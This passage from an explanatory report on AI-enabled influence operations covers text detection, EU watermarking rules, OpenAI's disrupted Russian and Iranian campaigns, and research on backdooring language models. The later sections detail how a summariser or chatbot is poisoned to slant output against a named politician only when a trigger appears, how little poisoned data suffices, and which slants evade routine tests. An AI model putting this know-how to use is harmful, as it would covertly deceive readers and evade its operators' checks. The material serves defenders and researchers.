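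On a combined measure of performance, where 1 is perfect, a volunteer who was free to check other sources scored 0.84, compared with 0.71 for the detector and 0.68 for a volunteer who read only the text. With one person in each role this is thin evidence, but it fits common sense that looking things up helps.

In another experiment, the researchers made some statements in real New York Times articles false by adding or removing words such as "not". With two changes in an article, the detector was right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Nearly all the words were still the reporters' own, so a test based on style had little to detect.

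When Macko and colleagues ran their detectors on news articles about American elections, they flagged 3.3% of the fake ones and 2.6% of the real ones as machine-written. Many people use models to polish or translate honest work. Knowing that a machine probably wrote an article should therefore barely change a reader's estimate of whether it is fake.

Authorship matters when the deception is about who is speaking. If one machine writes fifty messages praising Vale's rival and they appear to come from fifty constituents, readers are misled about public opinion even if every sentence is true. Schuster and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against this kind of impersonation. A flagged message still needs checking, because a real constituent may have asked a chatbot to help with a letter.

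### What EU law requires

In 2024 OpenAI dropped its plans to watermark ChatGPT's text after almost 30% of surveyed users said they would use ChatGPT less, according to Search Engine Journal. The EU's AI Act has since made marking a legal duty, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) explains who has to do what.

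The EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to add machine-readable marks to what their systems generate. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must tell people when a text on a matter of public interest is AI-generated and no person has reviewed it or taken editorial control. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

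The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the part for providers. According to the law firm Freshfields, the code requires a watermark on free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) puts the limit at roughly 150 words. It reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, explained the limit by saying that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts.

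The limit is reasonable on technical grounds, as the 40-token example showed, but it leaves out most posts an influence operation would write. The volunteer's social media posts about Vale's bribe and the news site's three-sentence summaries would usually fall below it. If the site served readers in the EU and published those summaries without human review, it would have to tell them that AI had written the text. Readers could not learn from that notice whether someone had slanted a summary against Vale.

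Companies have begun to watermark their models' output. In October, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) reported that OpenAI would watermark material generated in the EU. Anthropic chose to watermark text from its new models worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region, and it said it was working on older models.

Checking for the marks is harder. The law firm PLMJ says the code will restrict watermark detection for free-form text to specialists, because it is less reliable than other methods. The restriction makes some sense, since a member of the public could easily mistake a weak match for proof, and a propagandist could use an open tool to check posts before publishing them. But a local editor with a suspicious story about Vale may then have no way to run the test. In August Anthropic promised a detection service for programmers.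 On 2 December, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large technology companies were still struggling to let people check whether their tools had produced a text. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal led to the method Claude uses, told Byrne he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

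## Finding the operation behind the text

An editor who can't run a watermark test can still check who is posting the story about Senator Vale's bribe. If fifty accounts post it, and they were all created in the same week, post during another country's office hours and link to a website that appeared the day before, one organisation is probably behind them, whether a person or a model wrote the text. A detector might also flag fifty posts from constituents who each asked a chatbot to tidy up their grammar, even though there is no campaign.

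Looking for machine-generated text would also miss most of the material, since Macko and colleagues' detectors flagged fewer than 2% of the 2023 posts that matched fact-checked claims. Investigators therefore focus mostly on what connects the accounts.

### Accounts, timing, infrastructure and money

Timing is useful evidence of coordination, but coincidences are more common than they seem. If two people each post once a day at a random moment in a 16-hour waking day, the chance that they post within five minutes of each other is about 10 in 960, or 1%. The chance of this happening five days in a row is roughly one in 8 billion. But a platform with a million accounts has 500 billion pairs of accounts, so about 60 pairs would match by accident. Real users also react to the same events, such as a televised debate, which produces many more matches. Fifty accounts that repeatedly post at about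 the same times are much stronger evidence than two, especially if other people discussing the same subject don't post at those times.

A campaign's infrastructure is the websites, servers and accounts it runs on. In 2025 Graphika found 11 websites and 16 companion accounts that republished stories from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN in several languages while hiding their source. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that the operators carelessly left CGTN's logo on some thumbnail images, and left an image link in one site's code suggesting that they had made the site's logo with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

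The behaviour of accounts can also show what kind of organisation runs them, while a detector can only show that their comments are probably machine-written. OpenAI exposed a likely Chinese operation called Sneer Review in June 2025, and Graphika then found accounts on X using the same methods. Some praised China, some attacked it, and others supported Russia or the Iranian opposition, in campaigns that repeated every week. No government would want all of those messages, so Sadek and Fulde-Hardy suspect that a commercial firm with several clients runs the accounts.

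Payment records can also help investigators trace an operation. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that researchers from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions linked to a coordinator for Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations. An invoice shows who paid for a model but not how anyone used it.

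### What each observer can see

| Observer | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, uploaded drafts, the language of the requests and how users connect | Where the text ends up, and anything done with another company's model |
| Platform | Account registrations, logins, posting times and how many people saw a post | The prompts, and activity on other platforms |
| Outside researchers | Public posts, website registrations, archived pages and sometimes leaked documents | Private account data and most prompts |

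A provider can sometimes learn a lot about an operation that it can do little to stop. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose account the company banned in early 2026. The user asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports described an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, using AI models that ran on the operators' own computers. OpenAI couldn't see what those models wrote, but its investigators searched public sources and found online activity consistent with some of the tactics described.

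Operators also divide their work among several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation, Stop News, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI had banned the operation a year earlier. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the activity looked like the work of a marketing firm and that the finished videos appeared on YouTube. OpenAI could see the prompts, the video companies could see the clips being made, and YouTube could see who watched them.

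### August 2026: from social media posts to a false institute

The Burke Institute inquiry shows how investigators move from one kind of evidence to another. OpenAI started with a group of ChatGPT accounts that were producing social media posts. The users prompted in Russian and connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, so operators there need a VPN. But plenty of ordinary Russians use VPNs too, so at this point the investigators had only grounds for suspicion.

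OpenAI then traced the posts to X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some came from accounts with the institute's name and logo, and others from apparently ordinary people who did little except share its articles. The institute's account also replied to real Substack writers, usually asking them to follow its channel.

The posts led to the institute's website, where an article about Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call that combination of parties the traffic-light coalition, and "svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. A Slavic speaker had probably written the article and put it through a translation program. On its own, this is weak evidence of a link to Russia, because the institute claimed to be in Israel, where many people speak Russian. It is stronger when combined with the fact that people who appeared to be in Russia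 were promoting the same website and asking ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian.

Two of the users connected the institute to other outlets. One wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine and the German government. The other made logos for a dozen channels, including Lahme Ente, aimed at Germany, France, Poland, Turkey and the United States, and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. No one could have inferred from a single post that the channels and the institute shared staff.

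Reporters then found traces of the operation without needing access to ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) contacted one of the institute's listed experts, who hadn't known that the site was using her name. Other listed experts had died before the institute existed. Archived copies showed that the website was online in February 2025 but published nothing until October. The institute rejected the suggestion that it wasn't a legitimate think tank.

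A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI couldn't establish how they were connected to the users in Russia. They may have been partners in the deception or victims of it.

### October 2026: Dark Clark

The Russian front in Latin America described earlier was called the Social Research Center and presented itself as a platform for research on India's relations with the region. OpenAI named the operation Dark Clark after "Mia Clark", the centre's invented leader.

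In this case the prompts revealed the structure of the organisation. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior, and those reports covered wage scales, hiring and dismissals. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that OpenAI concluded from this that the Russians probably controlled the centre and weren't merely working for it or watching it. The inference is reasonable, since an outside observer would have little reason to discuss staff pay. Outside researchers could have read all of the centre's 60 or more articles without learning this, because the writers didn't know it either.

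#### Checking what the operators claimed

The operators also claimed successes in their reports to superiors, and these claims needed checking. In one report, they said that in May 2026 they had posed as an education authority in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a wartime Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews, and he is still hated in Poland. According to Lautman, the operators reported that some schools had complied and sent back photographs.

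NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) mentions a Peruvian newspaper's report that one such event took place. A Polish outlet then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who profess support for Bandera. The event, the press coverage and the politician's reaction are all public, but the fake email that supposedly started it all is known mainly from the operators' own account. An assessor should ask when the operators first described the event, because anyone can claim credit for a news story after reading it.

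The doubt is justified, because OpenAI found that these operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. Other claims had better support. According to Johnson, the operation released a fake recording during protests in Bolivia of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial. The operation also spread a fake recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians.

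The operators' boasting also makes them harder to identify. They asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for stunts that others had already linked to Politology, including a fabricated story that Argentina's President Milei had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Both facts would make sense if they worked for Politology. But people who habitually claim other people's successes might well claim Politology's too, so their claims of credit prove little. OpenAI did not name an organisation, and the investigators who found the Politology invoices did not connect those accounts to Dark Clark.

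### October 2026: Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time used ChatGPT much more directly. Its operators wrote their prompts mostly in Persian and had the model polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran. They then used it to draft emails from seven invented journalists offering the articles to editors.

OpenAI could trace the work by its bylines. Antoniuk reports that the company found nearly 100 articles under these names, published in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. OpenAI thought the activity resembled a commercial firm's work for a client but couldn't identify the firm.

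The number of articles overstates how many editors the operation fooled, because it includes syndicated copies. Also, at least one of the seven invented authors posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can publish without staff review. Middle East Monitor, a British site, is a clearer case of the operation fooling editors. NBC News, cited by NPR, counted at least 21 articles there by four of the invented authors, whose pages the site has since removed.

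The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. They had to find readers for these themselves, and the comments drew few likes, views or replies. Text they produced with the same model did fairly well when an established outlet carried it.

### Rating impact with the Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates these operations by how far their material has spread, using a scale that Ben Nimmo devised when he was director of investigations at Graphika. He wanted researchers to be able to apply it as soon as they found an operation, using only evidence they could observe and check (Nimmo, 2020, *The Breakout Scale*). The scale doesn't measure changes in opinion, because that takes the kind of experiment described earlier, or whether an operation met its goals, because investigators rarely know what those were.

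| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into mainstream news coverage |
| 5 | Repetition by prominent people, such as celebrities or politicians |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

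Most operations OpenAI has reported score 1 or 2. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI described a Chinese-linked campaign against American data centres and found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. The August and October cases scored higher.

| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Signs of a real audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute | Posts promoting the website | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
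| Dark Clark | Reports to superiors | Press stories, official denials and a politician's reaction | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Polishing articles and pitches | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Writing comments in batches | Very few | 2 |

Johnson and Lautman both report that OpenAI rated Dark Clark a 5, the first time it has given that rating to an operation it disrupted. NPR explains that the Russian operation rated so highly because a political figure had publicly responded to it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives the separate ratings for the Iranian articles and comments.

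One person can change an operation's category. Without the Polish politician's comment, the school hoax would have been a story in a few newspapers, which is Category 4. One could also argue for Category 6, because schools that hold events on a fake official's orders have taken concrete action. The categories don't measure how many people believed the hoax. An official denial may reach more people than the rumour, so a government that responds quickly can raise an operation's score.

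*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale works well for campaigns that depend on going viral and less well for those that don't. The Burke Institute may be an example of the second kind, since OpenAI was more worried by the credible-looking institution the operators had built than by its small audience. Vale's case is more extreme. A summariser with a hidden slant against her would stay on one news site and might never rise above Category 1, yet it could reach every reader of that site's political coverage for months.

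### What the operators gained from AI

Dark Clark's operators mostly used ChatGPT for paperwork. In most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign material, although they did have it write some fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that they were looking for a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that this helped get them caught.

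OpenAI can describe only what operators did with ChatGPT, so its account may understate how much AI helps propagandists. It wrote that the two October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with some tasks made easier. But a team that thinks ChatGPT will refuse a request, or report it, may use ChatGPT to write its reports and another model to make its forgeries. The Chinese law enforcement user did something similar, editing reports in ChatGPT while colleagues apparently used models on their own machines. Paperwork's share of Dark Clark's ChatGPT prompts is therefore a poor estimate of its share of the operation's total AI use.

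In the Iranian case, the model probably supplied a skill the operators lacked. Linvill thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. That skill would be worth more than the roughly 30 cents per post that Musser's cost analysis implies a model saves people who could write the text themselves.

Good English alone doesn't attract readers. In a Russian-linked operation that OpenAI called Fish Food, some posts written by ChatGPT got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the main reason was the popularity of the accounts that posted them. This is a fairer test than most of the evidence on distribution because the posts came from the same model and operators. It isn't a true experiment, though, since the operators may have given their best posts to their most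 popular accounts.

Among the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed material in real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is partly true by definition if reach is measured on the Breakout Scale, because mainstream coverage scores a 4. But the Iranian operation shows the same difference in counts of likes and replies.

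### Evidence from outside OpenAI

The nine operations that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed also produced a lot of content but drew small audiences. CopyCop, a Russian operation that copies and rewrites news articles with language models, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Its sites often carried nearly identical headlines, and some accidentally published the operators' instructions to the model, as DCWeekly had done.

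Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's evidence on reach is more mixed than their conclusion suggests. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 pro-Chinese YouTube channels, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. They still judge that it failed with real audiences, because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. They may be right, since operators can buy views. But many people watch videos without commenting, so missing comments are weak evidence that nobody watched. VIGINUM, France's agency for detecting foreign digital interference, reported that CopyCop had become highly visible, while Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that its posts got minimal engagement. Both findings can be accurate if many people saw the material, perhaps in news coverage about it, and few responded.

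The most ambitious plans on record appear in leaked papers about GoLaxy, a Chinese company. In them, the company claims to have built AI into systems that collect data, profile individual users and write messages tailored to them, for use in large influence operations. Pamir Consulting, an American firm, alleges that GoLaxy has links to the Chinese military. GoLaxy has denied the allegations. By November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no convincing evidence of a campaign of this kind.

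An assessor can conclude little from that gap, because the company may be overselling a product that barely works to win customers, or the product may work so well that it is hard to notice. The autonomous Iranian and Chinese campaigns reported in 2026 make GoLaxy's technical claims more believable, but those campaigns were crude and don't show whether GoLaxy ever ran one. The best evidence would be a network of accounts that matches the methods in the papers in detail, or a customer's record of what the company delivered.

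### Which operations are missing

The record may be missing the best-run campaigns, which could distort it badly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 clumsy operations and 20 careful ones are running, and that investigators catch half of the clumsy ones and one in twenty of the careful ones. They would then know of 40 clumsy operations and one careful one. Nearly 98% of the operations in published reports would be clumsy, compared with 80% of all those running.

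OpenAI called Dark Clark the most complex attempt to run a false front that it had disrupted. The operators hid their role from their own employees but described it in text that OpenAI could read. If they had written their reports in an ordinary word processor, OpenAI would have had much less evidence. Other careful operations have probably avoided that mistake.

Providers' reports don't include operations that run open-weight models on their own computers, unless someone mentions them in a prompt to a hosted model. Such operations are likely to become more common as open-weight models improve. When a provider reports fewer operations than the year before, propagandists may have given up, or they may have moved to models that nobody monitors. Platforms and outside researchers have a better chance of telling which, because the accounts and websites remain visible whichever model wrote the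 text.

Operators' exaggerated claims of success push estimates of impact upward. Staff have an incentive to tell their superiors that a campaign worked, and hired firms have the same incentive with their clients. OpenAI warned that Dark Clark's claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". This exaggeration doesn't make up for the operations missing from the estimates, because it inflates the apparent effect of campaigns that investigators have found and provides no information about the others.

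OpenAI decides which cases to publish, and it has a commercial interest in showing both that its monitoring works and that its product gave propagandists little help. Nimmo, who invented the scale it uses to rate operations, is on its staff and has worked on its investigations. None of this makes the findings false, and reporters independently confirmed several of them. But outsiders can check a published article or a website registration much more easily than a description of someone's prompts, so an assessor should rely most on the parts of each case that left public traces.

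## How a slant that appears only on certain inputs differs from an open one

A contractor who plants a slant against Senator Vale in the news site's summariser leaves no fake accounts or websites for investigators to trace, because the site publishes the slanted summaries itself.

### From wrong answers to slanted ones

An ordinary backdoor makes a model give a wrong answer when the input contains a trigger. For example, a backdoored image classifier labels photographs correctly unless they contain a certain pattern of pixels, in which case it gives the label the adversary chose. A backdoored program that sorts product reviews might label every review of one brand as positive, but anyone who reads a furious review can see that its label is wrong.

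Model spinning is harder to catch because the slanted output must also be a good answer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that this is possible only when a task has many acceptable answers. Two competent editors could summarise the article about Vale differently, one leading with her clinic and the other with her missed meetings, and neither would be wrong. A spun model only has to produce an acceptable summary that suits the adversary.

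When only one answer is right, a model can't slant its answer and still be correct. This applies to a program that labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or adjective, and to a chatbot asked which committee Vale sits on. Someone could train the chatbot to name the wrong committee, but that would be an ordinary backdoor, and a reader could look up the answer.

### Four aims, and how well one model met them

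A spun summariser has to summarise well whether or not the trigger is present, because poor summaries would make readers suspicious. It must slant its summaries when the trigger is present, and only then.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this on BART, a language model with 140 million parameters, very small by today's standards. They altered it to write positive summaries of BBC news articles that contained the word "Bolshevik". They then replaced a name in test articles with this trigger word and compared the model's summaries with and without it. A separate program judged whether each summary was positive.

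They measured quality with ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a model's summary shares with one written by a person:

ROUGE-1 = 100 × 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the model's summary + words in the person's summary)

Two 20-word summaries with eight words in common would score 40.

| Aim | Measure | Original model | Spun model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise well without the trigger | ROUGE-1 | 41.7 | 41.9 |
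| Summarise well with the trigger | ROUGE-1 | 41.7 | 40.2 |
| Slant with the trigger | Positive summaries | 41.2% | 65.3% |
| Don't slant without the trigger | Positive summaries | 41.2% | 40.3% |

The trigger made about 24 more summaries in every 100 positive and lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.5 points. Other slants also worked. The share of negative summaries rose from 58.8% to 73.6%, and the share that described the events as some kind of success rose from 14.6% to 43.4%, with a larger loss of quality.

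The aims conflict. When the researchers stopped requiring that summaries be good with the trigger and unslanted without it, at least 99.5% of the triggered summaries counted as positive, but their ROUGE-1 score fell below 2 because they had almost nothing to do with the articles.

Both measures are weaker than they look. ROUGE-1 ignores truth and tone. For a test article about a lion that had escaped from a South African park, the spun model's summary called the animal "a badass lion" and scored slightly higher than the original model's sober one. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021), an earlier version of the work, includes two summaries of an article about Michelin buying a tyre-fitting business. The model wrote that the price was undisclosed when the trigger was absent, and that it was £1.5 billion when the trigger was present. At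 least one of these is false, so "correct by the standard metrics" is a much lower standard than an editor would apply.

The program that judged sentiment had learned from Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, and the researchers had also used it as the target when they altered the model. The model could therefore have learned to score well with that program instead of to persuade readers. This clearly happened to some extent when they spun GPT-2 to write positive news text. The program rated 94.4% of the triggered texts as positive, but one published sample repeatedly uses the word "fantastic" about food, education and jobs. Nobody tested whether any of these outputs changed readers' opinions.

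### Where the slant failed

Some articles were hard to slant because a summariser can't write a positive and coherent summary of a story that contains only bad news. The slant also depended on where the trigger name appeared in the article, which an adversary who doesn't write the articles can't control.

Results varied greatly with the type of text. On short dialogues, the share of positive summaries rose by 23.5 percentage points. On Newsroom, a large collection of articles from 38 publishers, it rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and ROUGE-1 fell by 3.7 points. If an adversary had tested a model only on BBC articles, the attack could easily work less well than expected when another news site used the model.

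The slant worked in translation, but it reduced quality more than it did in summarising. The standard quality score for German to English fell from 39.4 to 32.1. The test sentences were short, so changing one word could change the meaning.

The size of the effect also depended on the trigger. Across 15 triggers, the increase in positive summaries ranged from 8.4 to 29.5 percentage points. Common single words such as "Michael" were near the top. Most real two-word names, including "Prime Minister" and "David Attenborough", gave increases of about 10 points, while three invented personal names gave between 22 and 28. The pattern is too irregular to predict the effect for "Senator Vale", but it gives no reason to expect a smaller effect for a little-known politician.

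Sometimes the change was also visible without the trigger. On summaries of patents, the original model was positive 83.6% of the time. The spun model was positive 91.7% of the time with the trigger but 44.3% without it, probably because its training had discouraged positive wording everywhere else. GPT-2 showed a smaller drop of the same kind, from 48.3% to 34.8%. An operator who compared either model with the original on ordinary text would have noticed the change, even without knowing the trigger. The BBC result, where the change was better hidden, is the best case for the adversary.

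### Platform attacks and supply-chain attacks

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call it a platform attack when an adversary runs a spun model and posts its output. In a supply-chain attack, the adversary can corrupt the training data, a base model that the victim will train to summarise, or a finished summariser that the victim will train further on their own articles.

The researchers tried all three supply-chain routes on the BBC articles. The original model's summaries were positive 41.2% of the time.

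| What the adversary corrupted | Positive summaries with the trigger, after the victim's own training | Increase | ROUGE-1 with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 53.7% | 12.5 pp | 40.6 |
| Base model | 47.6% | 6.4 pp | 38.1 |
| Finished summariser | 44.8% | 3.6 pp | 41.4 |

Poisoned data transferred the most slant, but the researchers used a lot of it. They added 79,960 slanted examples to 204,045 clean ones, so 28% of the enlarged set was poisoned. A victim who read a few dozen examples would almost certainly have seen some slanted ones. The victim's model also became 2.1 points more positive without the trigger, so the trigger accounts for only about 10 of the 12.5 points.

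The result for the finished summariser is more encouraging for defenders. When the victim trained it further on clean articles, the slant fell from 24.1 points to 3.6. If Vale's news site trained its summariser further on its own archive, it might remove most of a simple backdoor without knowing it was there.

Such attacks have become easier to imagine because so many people now download models from strangers. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counted more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has altered them to stop refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. The count measures exposure and doesn't show that anyone has hidden a backdoor in these models. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, Microsoft researchers have since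 backdoored AI agents by editing just a few of a model's internal units, so inspecting the training data isn't always enough to find a backdoor.

### Chatbots with a hidden view of one politician

BART could do only the task its users had trained it for. Today's chatbots follow many kinds of instructions. Later researchers asked whether a small amount of bad data could bias such a chatbot against a single person.

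In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) tested a slant that appears only on certain inputs, using Alpaca, an early open chatbot trained to follow instructions on 52,000 examples. They replaced some of these examples with questions about Joe Biden and subtly negative answers. They then asked the chatbot 200 new questions about him.

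| Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Negative answers about Biden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 26 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 52 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 520 | 1% | 44.5% |

Answers on other subjects hardly changed. The trigger here was a topic rather than one fixed word. The effect levelled off at about 520 examples, partly because some questions leave no room for a slant, as expected from the argument about spinning. For example, the question of whom Biden served under as vice president has only one right answer.

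GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average for answers about Biden fell from 7.3 before the poisoning to 5.3 afterwards, while the average for general answers stayed at about 5. The bias itself seems to have lowered the grade. An operator who checked the quality of answers about each politician separately could have noticed the drop, but one who looked only at the overall average would not have.

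Some subjects were easier to slant than others. With 520 examples, negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%, while those about abortion rose only from 10% to 32%. Yan and colleagues suspect that a model's existing attitude is easier to override when its original training text contained little about the subject, which would make a new senator an easier target than a president.

In these experiments, someone else planted the slant without the chatbot developer's knowledge. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, instead considered a developer who plants the slant and then shares the model with unsuspecting users. Such a developer can use as much slanted data as they like, because nobody else will inspect it. The researchers ran more than 1,000 evaluations, mainly on Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, and had another model score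 how negative each answer was on a scale from 0 to 1.

With Yan and colleagues' method, the score for answers about Biden rose from 0.13 to between 0.39 and 0.53, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, stayed at 46%. A site that chose its model by exam results would have seen no difference. Another method lowered the model's accuracy to about 20% in some runs, so exam results can still reveal a careless adversary's tampering.

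Das and colleagues could hardly make the model more positive. Their best score was 0.10, compared with 0.13 before. Yan and colleagues had found something similar with Alpaca, which was already positive about Biden 82.5% of the time. BART's summaries of BBC news started out mostly negative, and the positive slant had the larger effect on them. A slant seems to have the most effect when the model starts out leaning the other way. The contractor who wants to harm Vale would therefore do best with a summariser that currently describes her favourably.

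*Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 100 negative question-and-answer pairs, mixed with 100 ordinary ones, were enough to produce a hostile stance towards one public figure in four small open models. Between 73% and 88% of the models' answers about that person were then negative. The experiment compares these answers with answers on other subjects, not with the same models' earlier answers about that person. One of the four, Llama 3.1, had already described the person negatively in the researchers' separate audit of unaltered models, so some of the hostility may have been there from the start.

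### How many poisoned documents it takes

These experiments corrupted the later stages of training, when a developer uses thousands of chosen examples. Before that, in a stage called pretraining, a model learns from billions of words of web text, and almost anyone can publish a web page. Researchers had long assumed that an adversary would need to control a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1%, which is a huge amount for a large model.

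In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Although the larger models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smaller ones, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size, while 100 were not.

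For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016% of the text. At the old figure of 0.1%, the adversary would have needed 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many.

Nobody has measured how many web pages it would take to plant a slant in pretraining, such as one against Vale. It could take fewer than 250 or many thousands. The 250 documents in this experiment planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, which is simple to learn and has none of the conflicting aims of spinning. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues also made models switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests, but never tested a slant. The number needed can differ a lot between behaviours. Yan and colleagues needed about ten times as many examples to make Alpaca insert a line of code into its answers as to make it noticeably negative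 about Biden.

The slant would also have to survive post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, although they found that more clean pretraining gradually weakened a backdoor. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that two behaviours survived post-training when 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned: producing gibberish in response to a trigger, and preferring one product over another. The product preference is the closest of these behaviours to a political slant, but it had no trigger, so it affected every user. A backdoor meant to switch off the model's refusals didn't survive.

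*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor affecting the commands an AI agent runs, rather than the opinions it expresses, survived clean post-training in models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that backdoors planted by simple methods fade as users keep training a model, but one designed to last kept more than 99% of its effect. The news site's own training therefore helps protect against a careless contractor but offers little protection against an expert.

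### The three misuses compared

| | False stories on request | Viewpoint tuning | Triggered slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | None | Dozens to thousands of slanted examples, or one written instruction | Dozens to hundreds of examples in fine-tuning; unknown in pretraining |
| Who is deceived | Readers | Users and readers, and the operator if a supplier did it secretly | The same people, and the deception can outlast the operator's own tests |
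| Visibility in routine tests | The model is unaltered, so only its willingness to comply shows | Invisible in tests of competence, plain in matched political questions | Usually invisible unless the test includes the trigger |
| Survival of further training | Nothing to survive, though more safety training can increase refusals | Little tested; an untriggered product preference survived post-training | Simple backdoors fade, while some designed to last do not |
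| Best place to detect it | The provider's records and the accounts that post the stories | Comparison with the original model before adoption | The training data, and tests with likely names before adoption |
| Evidence of real use | Plentiful, including many of the operations OpenAI has exposed | Openly labelled models, and the altered instructions behind Grok's statements on South Africa | No confirmed political case |

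A model that is oddly hostile to one person, as in the last row, hasn't necessarily been tampered with. Min and colleagues audited five ordinary models on 12 sensitive topics, looking for answers that were unusually uniform and that disagreed with those of other models. They found such answers on nine of the topics. Mistral, for example, was consistently positive about how Tesla is run. The researchers don't claim that anyone intended this, since models pick up such habits from their training text. An assessor who found a slant against Vale would need other evidence, such as records of who supplied the training data, before accusing the contractor.

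Accidental slants also make planted ones harder to recognize. If models that nobody is known to have altered show some oddity on nine of 12 topics, a planted slant can be mistaken for another accidental one.

### Is triggered slant still a separate threat?

In 2021 Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argued that model spinning differs in kind from fine-tuning a model on partisan writing, as the Middlebury researchers had done with extremist manifestos. Fine-tuning works only if such writing exists, and nobody has written thousands of slanted articles about an emerging politician or a product that came out last week. In the first version of their work, they add that an adversary would have to write slanted summaries by hand, because a model that produces them automatically is what the attack is meant to create.

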